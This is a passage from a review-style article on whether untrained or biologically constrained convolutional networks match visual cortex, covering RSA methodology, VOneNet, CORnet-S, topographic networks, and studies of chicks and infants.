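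All of these correlations are tiny because each person saw each photograph only once and fMRI is noisy. Each photograph's average brightness, a single number, scored 0.054 at V1. An untrained network can therefore reach the noise ceiling in these data without representing anything more complicated than brightness.

### Image size and batch normalisation

The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide but were compared with the brain using images 224 pixels wide, as is common practice. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger showed the networks the same photographs at six sizes. At 32 pixels, the network trained by backpropagation and the untrained network scored about the same, 0.046 and 0.045. At 224 pixels, the backpropagation network's score had fallen to 0.023 and the untrained network's had risen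 to 0.053.

A filter three pixels wide covers about 9 per cent of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1.3 per cent of a 224-pixel one, so the filters covered much smaller parts of each object than in training. But two larger networks trained on 224-pixel images also matched V1 best when the images were small, so the mismatch between training and test sizes cannot alone explain the result. The untrained network's lead at 224 pixels also did not depend on the finer detail in large images. It was 0.035 when Leutenegger removed that detail by shrinking the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again, compared with 0.030 for the ordinary photographs.

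The trained and untrained networks also differed in their normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. These values come from the images used in training. An untrained network keeps the default values of 0 and 1, so the step does almost nothing. Random weights might therefore not have been the reason for the higher score.

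Leutenegger tested this by passing images through the untrained network to collect realistic means and standard deviations, without changing any convolutional weights. With statistics collected at the same image size as the test, the untrained network still led at V1, by 0.027 or 0.022 depending on which images supplied the statistics. Collecting the statistics from small images and testing on large ones lowered the score more. Normalisation therefore did not create the lead, but it did change the network's score, and two studies that report an "untrained" network can differ in the normalisation statistics they use.

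### A shared response profile

In November 2026 Leutenegger traced the V1 result to a choice in how the brain data were prepared. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) repeats the comparison using both RSA and ridge regression, and adds the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people saw photographs of everyday scenes several times each. With regression, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets, and in all eight people in the second.

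The RSA result depended on whether the analysis removed each voxel's average response. Some voxels respond more than others to almost any image, so the responses to different images share a common profile. Leaving this profile in affects which images seem alike.

| Image | Responses of the three voxels | After subtracting each voxel's average |
|---|---|---|
| A (weak) | 2, 3, 10 | 0.5, −4.5, −3.5 |
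| B (weak) | 0, 7, 8 | −1.5, −0.5, −5.5 |
| C (strong) | 3, 8, 19 | 1.5, 0.5, 5.5 |
| D (strong) | 1, 12, 17 | −0.5, 4.5, 3.5 |

A and B differ by 2 in the first voxel, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and so do C and D. But the usual distance in RSA is one minus the correlation between two patterns. With the original responses, that distance is 0.32 between A and B but only 0.09 between C and D. The second pair seems more alike just because both images evoke strong responses. Subtracting each voxel's average makes the distance 0.86 for both pairs.

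In V1, images with more contrast tended to evoke stronger responses, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.28 in the three people from THINGS. The untrained network's table of distances depended heavily on how strongly each image drove the network, much more than the trained network's did. Both networks matched the strength of the brain's response to each image about equally well. The untrained network scored higher because response strength dominated its distances, as it dominated the brain's when the common profile was left in.

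Leutenegger correctly predicted that the same effect would appear in the Natural Scenes Dataset if the profile stayed in the data. With the dataset's standard preparation, which removes each voxel's average within a scanning session, the untrained network trailed by 0.012. Without that preparation, it led by 0.116 and was ahead in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength from both tables turned that lead into a deficit of 0.009.

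The result also depends on other analysis choices. Leutenegger ran 28 distinct versions of the RSA on the THINGS data. Five reliably favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one, and fourteen favoured neither. In the Natural Scenes Dataset with standard preparation, none favoured the untrained network and thirteen favoured the trained one. In THINGS, the untrained network kept a small lead when the analysis used ordinary straight-line distance. A common profile cannot affect that distance, and the lead remains unexplained.

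In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with each feature map averaged over a 4 by 4 grid, predictions from the untrained network correlated with V1 responses at 0.342 and those from the trained network at 0.395. Training therefore improved the fit by only about a sixth. A model with no network, consisting of a map of brightness and a map of local contrast, scored higher than both, at 0.417. In these data, an untrained network's high score at V1 may reflect only the brightness and contrast that random filters pass on.

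The result was different in a later region that responds to objects, where the brightness and contrast maps predicted the responses worse than both networks. The trained network again did better than the untrained one in all eight people. The networks must have captured something beyond brightness and contrast in this region, and training added to it.

### Early areas and later areas

Amr Farahat and Martin Vinck also found that random-weight networks can predict responses in early visual cortex well if they are complex enough, but do not predict later areas well. Leutenegger's paper also cites Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) as reporting that untrained convolutional networks can rival trained ones as models of visual cortex.

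Random weights don't always do well, even in early areas. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) reports that the second layer of a trained network predicted V2's responses to textures well, but that replacing the weights of its first two layers with random numbers between −1 and 1 increased the error. Shuffling the trained weights gave a slightly smaller error than drawing new ones, so the sizes of the weights seem to matter a little even when their arrangement is random. This is another reason to report how an untrained network's weights were chosen.

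*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs and colleagues, 2021) compared untrained and trained networks on human IT, a later area of the ventral stream, with and without weighting their features to fit the brain data. Gokce and Schrimpf found that before any training, some networks match neural responses to a degree, but none behaves more than slightly like humans.

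### Mouse visual cortex

Networks with random weights have predicted neural responses especially well in mice. Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition ...*, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons to natural images in four visual areas, including V1. They predicted the responses from several layers of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network did better than classical models of visual neurons, but a copy with random weights did as well as the trained one. Unlike in primates, the order of the layers did not match any order among the areas.

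A mouse's visual areas form a shallower and more parallel network than a monkey's, and mice have little use for most of ImageNet's categories. Cadena and colleagues suggest that models of mouse vision may need to train on the visual tasks that matter to a mouse. They found that training on object photographs added nothing, which leaves open whether another kind of training would help. Their result also weakens the case that wiring explains how well networks match the primate ventral stream in particular. If random convolutional features predict neurons equally well in a visual system with a different organisation, part of their success probably comes from general properties of images and of regression.

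### Searching for an architecture

All these studies took an existing architecture and left it untrained. Kuhn, Saba-Sadiya and Roig (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, instead searched for architectures that match the brain when their weights are random. They presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Their evolutionary search began with a population of random stacks of convolution and pooling layers. For each one, a ridge regression predicted fMRI responses from the last layer's output, and the architecture's fitness was the correlation between predictions and recordings on held-out images. Averaging over ten sets of random weights made it unlikely that an architecture would score well by chance. The program deleted the worse half of the population, then refilled it by combining and altering the survivors. It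 could add or remove layers and change the size, spacing and number of filters. Each search ran for 100 generations.

The researchers ran separate searches for V2, V4 and IT, using data from five people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Repeated searches for the same area produced almost identical architectures, with five layers for V2, six for V4 and nine for IT. The IT architecture contained a stack of layers nearly identical to the V4 architecture, and the V4 architecture contained a stack nearly identical to the V2 architecture. Kuhn and colleagues take this as evidence that computing features like those in IT requires earlier stages like those in V2 and V4.

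The next table compares the architecture found for IT with two standard ones. The scores are percentages of the variance that the noise ceiling allows. The trained networks learned only from CIFAR-10, which is much smaller than ImageNet.

| Network | Weights | V2, regression | V2, RSA | IT, regression | IT, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Random | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| AlexNet | Trained | 4.6 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
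| VGG-16 | Random | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| VGG-16 | Trained | 13.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Architecture found for IT | Random | 10.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Architecture found for IT | Trained | 8.8 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With random weights, the new architecture predicted IT better by regression than any trained network did, but it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance. The abstract also claims an advantage by RSA, but the scores contradict this. Training roughly tripled the new architecture's RSA match to IT and quadrupled its match to V2, while its regression scores fell. The search selected only for regression scores, which may be why it found architectures that do well by that measure.

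Kuhn and colleagues did not fit any network's weights to brain data before the regression, but their search used brain data to choose the architecture. A hundred generations of selection can put information about the recordings into the number of layers and the size of the filters, much as training puts information about photographs into the weights. They also do not describe a separate set of images, unused in the search, for testing the winning networks. Their result shows that architectures differ in how well their random features predict brain responses, and that a search can find good ones. It cannot show that such architectures would match the brain if they had been chosen without brain data, or that the brain's own wiring is similar.

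The 2014 search by Yamins and colleagues had also kept the filters random, but it selected for accuracy on labelled images, and the fit to IT improved without being a target. *Teacher Guided Architecture Search* (Bashivan and Tensen, 2018) instead used measurements from about 300 neurons in the primate visual system to guide a search, which found an architecture that made fewer errors on ImageNet than one found by a search guided by performance alone.

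### Chicks that have seen one object

Experimenters can control what a newborn animal sees from the moment it first opens its eyes, which gives them another way to separate the effects of wiring from those of experience. A newborn's brain is only loosely comparable to an untrained network, because evolution and neural activity before birth have shaped its connections, so they are not random.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used data from an earlier experiment with 35 chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so the researchers could test recognition by measuring which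 screen a chick stayed near. In the second week, they showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. The chicks recognised their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint as well as the familiar one.

The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around. They trained convolutional networks without labels, using 10,000 of these images for each rearing condition. To test a network, they froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on its last layer to tell the two objects apart. The classifier learned from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and was tested on the twelfth, where chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

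With an 18-layer network, the five training methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent. The best was SimCLR, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same picture, such as blurred or recoloured ones. A network can therefore learn features that help to recognise an object from new angles even if it has seen only one object from a narrow range of angles.

Untrained networks also did better than chance, and deeper ones did best. The table shows how depth affected the benefit of training with SimCLR.

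| Layers | Untrained | Trained with SimCLR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 points |
| 34 | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 points |

Pandey and colleagues interpret the layers as built-in knowledge about the structure of images. On this view, a deep network starts with more of that knowledge and has less to learn, while a shallow network can make up the difference from experience. The pattern held for training sets of between 5,000 and 80,000 pictures, so the deeper networks did not simply need more data. This result supports the idea that architecture and experience can substitute for each other, at least on an easy task with two objects.

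It is doubtful that brains learn by backpropagation, so the researchers also tested a method in which each block of layers learns from its own objective, with no error signal from later blocks. This method also raised performance well above that of untrained networks, so the result does not depend on backpropagation through the whole network.

The networks had some help in the test that the chicks did not. The classifier received labels and saw both objects from most angles, whereas a chick had seen one object from one range of angles. When the classifier learned from a single range, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. SimCLR also relies on alterations chosen by people, which train the network to ignore certain differences between pictures. These alterations add an inductive bias separate from the wiring. The study compared recognition, not brain activity, so it shows that limited visual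 experience can be enough to learn to recognize objects, but not whether chicks and networks do it in the same way.

### Two-month-old infants

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, including Truzzi and Cusack (2026), used fMRI to measure responses in the ventral stream while awake infants looked at pictures. After excluding scans with too much head movement, they had data from 101 infants aged about two months and 44 aged about nine months, which they compared with data from 17 adults. The 36 pictures showed three examples from each of 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts.

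Using RSA, the researchers found that the infants' brains already grouped pictures similarly to the adults' brains. In early visual cortex, the infants' table of similarities correlated with the adults' at 0.79 at both two and nine months. In ventral areas further forward, the correlation rose from 0.58 at two months to 0.65 at nine months. These ventral areas already responded more similarly to pictures from the same category, even after they controlled for size, colour and two measures of shape. The distinction between animals and inanimate objects was weak at two months and much stronger at nine.

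They then compared the infants and adults with trained and untrained versions of AlexNet. The trained network matched the brain better at every age. But the untrained network matched early visual cortex better in infants than in adults, as expected if experience gradually moves the brain away from what the wiring alone provides. The deep layers of the trained network best matched the later ventral areas at every age. A version trained without labels gave a similar pattern, so the match did not depend on category names, which a two-month-old does not know.

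Two months after birth, the features that a network learns from photographs already explain more about an infant's ventral stream than the network's wiring does. This counts against the idea that an untrained convolutional network is a good model of the infant's ventral stream. The choice of pictures may have made the infants' categories easier to detect, because the researchers picked them partly for producing strong and distinct responses in adults. But that cannot easily explain why infants whose eyesight was still poor showed the same groupings.

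At two months, categories were already present in the later ventral areas, but the lateral object-selective region behind them showed no reliable grouping, even though its signal quality was similar to that in early visual cortex. A simple feedforward model would not suggest this order. In a network that learns every stage from scratch, useful late features normally depend on useful features in earlier stages. In the infants, the later ventral areas evidently did not need this lateral region to mature first.

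A match between the infants and a trained network also does not prove that the infants learned the features they share with it. Training gives a network features that suit the statistics of natural images, and evolution could have given the brain similar features before birth. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants learned these categories in two months of seeing or their ventral areas could distinguish them from birth.

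## Adding biological structure to trained networks

Researchers can also keep the training the same and change the network. If two networks learn from the same images in the same way, and only one has a model retina or noisy V1 neurons, any consistent difference between them comes from that addition. Many of these studies measured brain alignment and robustness, which is the ability to recognise photographs that are blurred, noisy or otherwise altered. People do this much better than standard convolutional networks.

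### VOneNet: a fixed model of V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) first reports that networks with a layer that matched macaque V1 well tended to be harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. To test whether V1-like processing causes this robustness, Dapello, Marques and colleagues built VOneNets, which replace the first stage of a standard network with a fixed model of V1 called the VOneBlock. Only the later stages learn.

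Like HMAX, the VOneBlock starts with Gabor filters. HMAX's filters come in a regular set of sizes at four orientations, whereas the VOneBlock draws each filter's orientation, stripe width, size and shape at random from distributions measured in macaque V1. The kinds of cell that are common in V1 are therefore also common in the model.

Half of its 512 channels then act as simple cells, which set negative filter outputs to zero. The other half act as complex cells. Each combines two filters, *g* and *h*, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

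*c* = √(*g*² + *h*²), apart from a constant factor.

When a striped pattern slides under the filters, *g* and *h* rise and fall like the cosine and sine of its position. Since cos² + sin² = 1, *c* stays the same.

The last step adds noise like that of real neurons. In V1, the variance of a neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean, so a cell that fires 4 spikes on average has a standard deviation of 2, and one that fires 16 has a standard deviation of 4. The VOneBlock imitates this by replacing each response *z* with

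*z* + *N*(0, |*az* + *b*|) / *a*,

where *N*(0, *v*) is a random number with mean 0 and variance *v*, and the constants *a* and *b* convert the response into a realistic spike count for 25 milliseconds.

VOneNets outperformed their base networks by 18 per cent on a combined test of adversarial attacks and common corruptions such as blur, and they kept high accuracy on ImageNet. *System identification of neural systems* found that networks with this kind of front end also match V1 better, but not the later areas.

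### Which parts of the VOneBlock matter

In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) changed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and trained each version on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 categories. The control was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, averaged over the corruptions in each group. "Digital" includes JPEG compression and reduced contrast.

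| Network | Unaltered | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| With full VOneBlock | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Without neural noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Simple cells only | 52.8 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 28.0 |
| Complex cells only | 47.9 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 22.1 |
| Wide stripes only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
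| Narrow stripes only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 |

The full VOneBlock helped mainly with noisy images and lowered accuracy on unaltered ones by 6.6 points. Removing the neural noise recovered more than half of that loss but eliminated about two thirds of the gain on noisy images. Filters with wide stripes nearly doubled accuracy on blurred images, which have lost their fine detail, but did badly on sharp ones. Complex cells made the network worse at every kind of corruption, although Dapello and colleagues had found that they help against adversarial attacks. A biological feature can therefore improve one kind of robustness and harm another.

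*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) tested whether the gains require V1 measurements or come from Gabor filters in general. It compared two versions of the network without neural noise, one with filter settings drawn from the V1 data and one with settings drawn evenly from the same range. Averaged over 15 corruptions, ResNet18 classified 22.1 per cent of images correctly, the evenly sampled version 21.8 per cent and the V1 version 23.9 per cent. The V1 version did better than the evenly sampled one on all 15. In V1, the size of a cell's receptive field is related to the stripe width it prefers, so the V1 version lacked some combinations of the two that the other version included. The gain was small, but it came from the mix of filters found in V1, since evenly sampled Gabor filters gave none.

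Su and Kempe (2023) are more sceptical in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They point out that Dapello and colleagues used attacks one sixteenth as strong as the usual benchmark, in which an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. They repeated the test at full strength on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network. They also tried the scattering transform, a fixed set of striped filters at several scales, derived from mathematics without brain data. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains a network on attacked images.

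| First stage | Added noise | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | As in V1 | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| VOneBlock | None | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Scattering transform | Same for every unit | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Scattering transform | None | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% |

An ordinary network gets nothing right under this attack. The VOneBlock gave some protection and the scattering transform gave more than twice as much, though both needed noise. Su and Kempe tested only a small network on small photographs, so the ranking may differ on ImageNet. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that robustness to attacks depends on copying V1 closely. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) instead adds more biological structure by placing a model of the retina before the VOneBlock.

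### CORnet-S: four areas and recurrence

By 2019 the most accurate networks could have hundreds of layers, and it was no longer obvious which layer should correspond to which brain area. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes CORnet-S, a network built with one block of layers for each of V1, V2, V4 and IT.

The V1 block passes signals forward once. The other three blocks are recurrent, so each takes its own output as a new input and processes it again with the same convolutional weights. Signals pass through the V2 and IT blocks twice and through the V4 block four times. No connections run from later areas back to earlier ones. Reusing the weights keeps the longest forward path to 15 layers of weights, and the network still classified 73.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly.

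Recurrence also makes the model's responses change over time, unlike those of a feedforward network. Earlier recordings had shown that IT takes longer to represent the object in some images than in others. For each of 1,318 images, the researchers trained classifiers on the responses of 424 IT sites in successive 10-millisecond windows. The object solution time was when the classifier became as accurate as the monkey on that image. In the model, the first pass through the IT block stood for the first 150 milliseconds and the second pass for the later period. The model's solution times correlated with the monkeys' at 0.25. The model was never trained on timing, so the correlation is some evidence for recurrence, but with only two passes the model can do little more than separate images solved early from those solved late.

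CORnet-S led Brain-Score when it came out but later lost the lead. Its score of 0.471 was the average of four tests, including a timing test on which feedforward networks automatically scored zero. A feedforward network that matched CORnet-S on the other three tests would have scored 0.41.

The experiments on CORnet-S's circuitry are better controlled because they left out timing. Kubilius and colleagues changed one feature at a time and retrained the network. Having at least a few recurrent passes mattered most for the match to V4, IT and behaviour. A skip connection, which lets signals bypass part of a block, also helped, although it came from machine learning, not anatomy. Adding a fifth area did not help. But removing passes also reduces how much processing an image receives, so the comparison does not fully separate recurrence from depth. Every variant used training settings chosen for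 the original, and the researchers had used Brain-Score to guide their search through hundreds of architectures. They also stopped training when Brain-Score was highest, although accuracy was still rising.

### Four mechanisms from early vision

Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023) ran a more systematic test in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*. They added mechanisms to the first stage of the 50-layer network ResNet50, trained every version on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and compared the same layer of each version with V1.

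- **Centre-surround filters** subtract a wide Gaussian from a narrow one, so light in the middle of the receptive field excites a unit and light around it inhibits the unit, or the reverse. Training sets the widths.
- **Local receptive fields** here means a locally connected layer, with 3 by 3 windows and no weight sharing.
- **Normalisation** divides each response by the activity of other units. In the "tuned" form, *x*′ = *x* / (1 + Σ *p*ₖ*x*ₖ), where the *x*ₖ are the other channels' responses at the same place and the weights *p*ₖ are largest for channels far away in the layer's ordering. A response of 4 becomes 2 if the weighted sum is 1, and 1 if the sum is 3.
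- **Cortical magnification** enlarges the middle of the image and compresses the edges, because V1 devotes far more of its surface to the centre of gaze than to the periphery.

Brain-Score measured V1 alignment as the average of two scores. The first, linear predictivity, used partial least squares. The second, the property score, compared the distributions of 22 properties, such as preferred orientation and receptive field size, between the model's units and V1 neurons.

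| Added to ResNet50 | ImageNet accuracy | Predictivity | Properties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.3% | 0.295 | 0.805 | 0.550 |
| Centre-surround | 61.0% | 0.304 | 0.786 | 0.545 |
| Local receptive fields | 60.9% | 0.300 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| Divisive normalisation | 60.6% | 0.271 | 0.815 | 0.543 |
| Tuned normalisation | 60.8% | 0.274 | 0.820 | 0.547 |
| Cortical magnification | 54.8% | 0.370 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
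| Four together (tuned normalisation) | 55.1% | 0.357 | 0.852 | 0.605 |
| Adversarial training only | 55.5% | 0.352 | 0.809 | 0.581 |
| Four together and adversarial training | 44.8% | 0.430 | 0.829 | 0.629 |

Only cortical magnification improved the overall score by itself. The other three mechanisms together reached 0.555, barely above the baseline. But adding them to magnification improved the match to V1's properties, so the mechanisms depend on one another to some extent. Removing centre-surround filters from the full set did not change the overall score.

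The last two rows compare structure with training. The four mechanisms raised the overall score by 0.055, adversarial training raised it by 0.031, and both together raised it by 0.079. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, 0.086, which suggests that neither method simply replaces the other.

Magnification may have improved V1 scores partly by making the images larger. The test images fill the middle of the network's field of view, which is the part that magnification enlarges, and image size can change V1 scores considerably. Simply enlarging the images would have been a useful control. Magnification also reduced accuracy because it was always centred on the middle of the photograph, and the object was often elsewhere. Averaging the outputs from five crops raised the full model's accuracy from 55.1 to 59.9 per cent without affecting its V1 scores.

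Better V1 alignment did not make these networks more robust. Tuned normalisation was the only mechanism that improved accuracy on corrupted images by itself, from 27.8 to 28.3 per cent. Dapello and colleagues had found that the networks that best matched V1 also best resisted adversarial attacks, but that relationship evidently depends on how a network comes to match V1.

### Sampling the image like a retina

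da Costa, Kornemann and colleagues (2024) asked how much of V1's organisation follows from the retina. Ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, are packed densely at the centre of gaze and thinly further out. In *Convolutional neural networks develop major organizational principles of early visual cortex*, the authors model their density at a distance of *r* degrees from the centre as proportional to

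(1 + *r*/*k*)⁻², with *k* = 1.05.

Ten degrees from the centre of gaze, the density of retinal ganglion cells is less than 1 per cent of its central value. A new first layer resamples each photograph so that every ganglion cell gets an equal share of the image's width. This moves a point at distance *r* from the centre to a distance proportional to *kr* / (*k* + *r*), where *k* is a constant. In a picture with a radius of ten degrees, the innermost degree expands to fill 54 per cent of the radius.

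The researchers put this layer in front of CORnet-Z, a simpler, non-recurrent relative of CORnet-S, and trained it on ten ImageNet categories, with a standard CORnet-Z as the control. They then mapped the network's receptive fields with moving bars, as in brain scans. Receptive fields grew by 0.073 degrees for each degree of distance from the centre in the V1 layer, 0.133 in V2 and 0.230 in V4. In monkeys the figures are 0.042, 0.119 and 0.199. This growth hardly depends on learning, because a filter of fixed size covers more of the scene where the samples are further apart.

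V1 prefers lines that point towards the centre of gaze. The researchers expected resampling to produce this preference by bending other lines, since V1-like filters respond less to curves. The network did develop the preference, but its filters responded to curved lines about as well as to straight ones, so it had learned to compensate for the bending. The preference came from stripe width instead. Each filter responds to a narrow range of widths, and resampling moves stripes into that range at some places and out of it at others. This explanation predicts that the preference will reverse for wide stripes, which researchers could check with fMRI.

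### Topographic networks

The cortex also has a spatial layout that ordinary networks lack. Neurons that respond to similar features tend to be close together, which produces smooth maps of orientation in V1 and, further forward in the brain, patches that respond to faces or bodies. In a convolutional network, the order of the channels is arbitrary.

The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), published by Eshed Margalit and colleagues in 2024, gives every unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. It is trained to perform an ordinary image task without labels and to make nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. Orientation maps form in an early layer, and category patches form in a late one. The training objective doesn't specify orientations or faces, so a general preference for orderly layout seems to be enough to produce several kinds of map.

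In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people as they looked at faces, bodies, hands, tools, other objects that people can pick up, and objects that they cannot. On the underside of the brain, animate and inanimate categories occupied separate areas. On the left side of the brain, the areas for hands and tools overlapped, and responses were stronger to objects more closely related to action.

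Five TDANNs with different starting weights all separated animate from inanimate categories. Their overlap score, where 0.5 means no relationship, was 0.68 among body parts, 0.74 among objects and 0.51 between the two groups. None brought hands and tools together. A rule that places similar units side by side can only arrange similarities the network has learned, and training on still photographs does little to teach it what hands and tools have in common. The missing overlap between hands and tools may therefore be due more to the training task than to the layout rule.

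### Does the brain share weights?

TDANN's layers are still convolutional. All-TNN, which Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues published in 2025, drops weight sharing and adds a term to the objective that penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units. After training on photographs, All-TNN had smooth orientation maps and devoted more of its first layer to the centre of the image, and units in its last layer were clustered by object category. It also matched people better than convolutional networks did in how recognition varied with an object's position in the image. Convolutional layers have little scope for such variation because they apply the same weights at every position.

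Even if Rolls and his colleagues are right that synapses cannot copy one another's weights, neurons across the visual field might still end up with similar weights for another reason. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a blog post that grew out of a debate among researchers, gives one possible reason, suggested by the neuroscientist Blake Richards. If images have much the same statistics everywhere, neurons that learn separately will arrive at similar filters.

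Development could also repeat a circuit across the visual field. In *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024) sorted about 38,500 neurons in a fruit fly's optic lobe into 227 types. Each of the roughly 800 units of the fly's eye sends signals to its own L1 cell, which connects to its own Mi1 cell, so one rule about cell types describes all of these L1-to-Mi1 connections. This repetition is rather like a convolution, but the rules only specify which cell types connect, not that the connections have identical weights. Primate cortex may also rely much more on experience.

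The similarity does not hold over larger distances. As xcorr points out, the ground looks different from the sky, hands are usually in the lower half of the view, and eye movements keep bringing interesting things such as faces to the centre. Neurons that learn from such input should differ from place to place, as neurons in V1 do.

Removing weight sharing hardly changes current alignment scores. When Pogoncheff and colleagues removed it from one layer, the overall V1 score stayed at 0.550. Most recordings come from neurons that respond to a region near the centre of gaze, so the benchmarks seldom compare distant parts of the visual field. For now, the best reason to use weight sharing in a model of the brain is that it reduces the amount of training data needed.

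### Changing the learning and keeping the architecture

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) apply the biological constraint to how the network learns. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* describes a network with three stages from AlexNet, which represent V1, V2 and V4. Each stage learns from its own objective, without labels and without error signals from later stages.

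The network trains on artificial videos of eight frames, made by gradually shifting and resizing the view of a photograph. Each stage scales its responses to a video's frames to length 1 and averages them into a centroid. The centroid has length 1 if all the responses are the same, and 0.71 if it averages two responses at right angles. Training maximises the nuclear norm of all the centroids together, a measure of how far they spread out in different directions. For two centroids of length 1, the norm is 2 if they are at right angles and 1.41 if they coincide. Training therefore makes the network respond similarly to frames of the same video and differently to different videos, much like VisNet's trace rule. The first stage averages over two frames and a small region, and each later stage doubles both to match its larger receptive fields.

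The model was compared, using linear predictivity, with recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. It scored higher in all three areas than an AlexNet trained with labels, and about the same as one with adversarial training. Letting error signals pass between stages lowered the scores slightly. Networks with nearly the same wiring, trained on the same photographs, can thus differ in brain alignment because of how they learn.

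In V1, however, the best model was designed by hand rather than trained. It was a steerable pyramid, a fixed bank of striped filters at five scales and four orientations, followed by simple- and complex-cell operations. Training AlexNet with labels improved its V1 score only modestly over random weights. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the pyramid received images without the preprocessing that the networks need. But the pyramid's advantage was large, and the paper describes it as a repeat of earlier findings.

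Limiting the regression to a few units per neuron separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In V1, the random network came close to the supervised one only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

The first two stages of the model were also frozen, and the remaining layers of AlexNet were trained on top with labels. This network classified 48.5 per cent of distorted and stylised photographs correctly, compared with 43.4 per cent for the ordinary AlexNet and 39.1 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Its errors were also the most like people's, although it was less accurate than the ordinary AlexNet on normal photographs. A network with a frozen random first stage scored 43.9 per cent on the altered photographs, about the same as the ordinary AlexNet, so learning the first stage from labels brought no benefit on this test.

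### Could training have produced the same structure?

A less constrained network might learn these computations without help, in which case building them in would only save time. Pogoncheff and colleagues accept that deep networks can learn centre-surround filters by themselves, and da Costa's network learned curved filters that made up for a built-in distortion. But networks do not always learn what they are able to. AlexNet's first layer could represent many of the pyramid's filters, yet after training with labels it did much worse than the pyramid on V1 data. Pogoncheff and colleagues also cite work in which a model with built-in divisive normalisation showed a known form of suppression between orientations more often than a convolutional network trained on the same responses.

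The objection is weakest for topography and noise. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the network's output stays the same, so training on recognition alone doesn't favour one arrangement over another. A standard network has no source of randomness at test time. In Baidya and colleagues' experiment, adding noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.7 points, so ordinary training would tend to suppress such noise if it could.

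Biologically inspired features can also be introduced through training instead of being wired into the architecture. TDANN and All-TNN get their maps from an extra term in the objective. Training data can also reproduce some of the benefits of neural noise. When Baidya and colleagues added random noise to half of ResNet18's training images, its accuracy on corrupted images rose by 11 per cent in relative terms and its accuracy on unaltered ones fell by 6 per cent.

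The usual alignment measures would miss both the brain's spatial layout and its variability across trials. Shuffling the positions of a network's units doesn't change its linear predictivity or RSA score, and researchers average each neuron's responses over many presentations, which removes most of the noise. To test whether a model has either feature, they have to compare maps and single trials directly.

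## Surveys of many existing models

Training a new network for every question takes a lot of time and computing power, but laboratories have already made hundreds of trained networks public. In a survey, researchers score these networks as they are on the same brain recordings and look for properties that go with a high score. These properties can include architecture type, number of layers, training images, training objective, and accuracy at naming objects.

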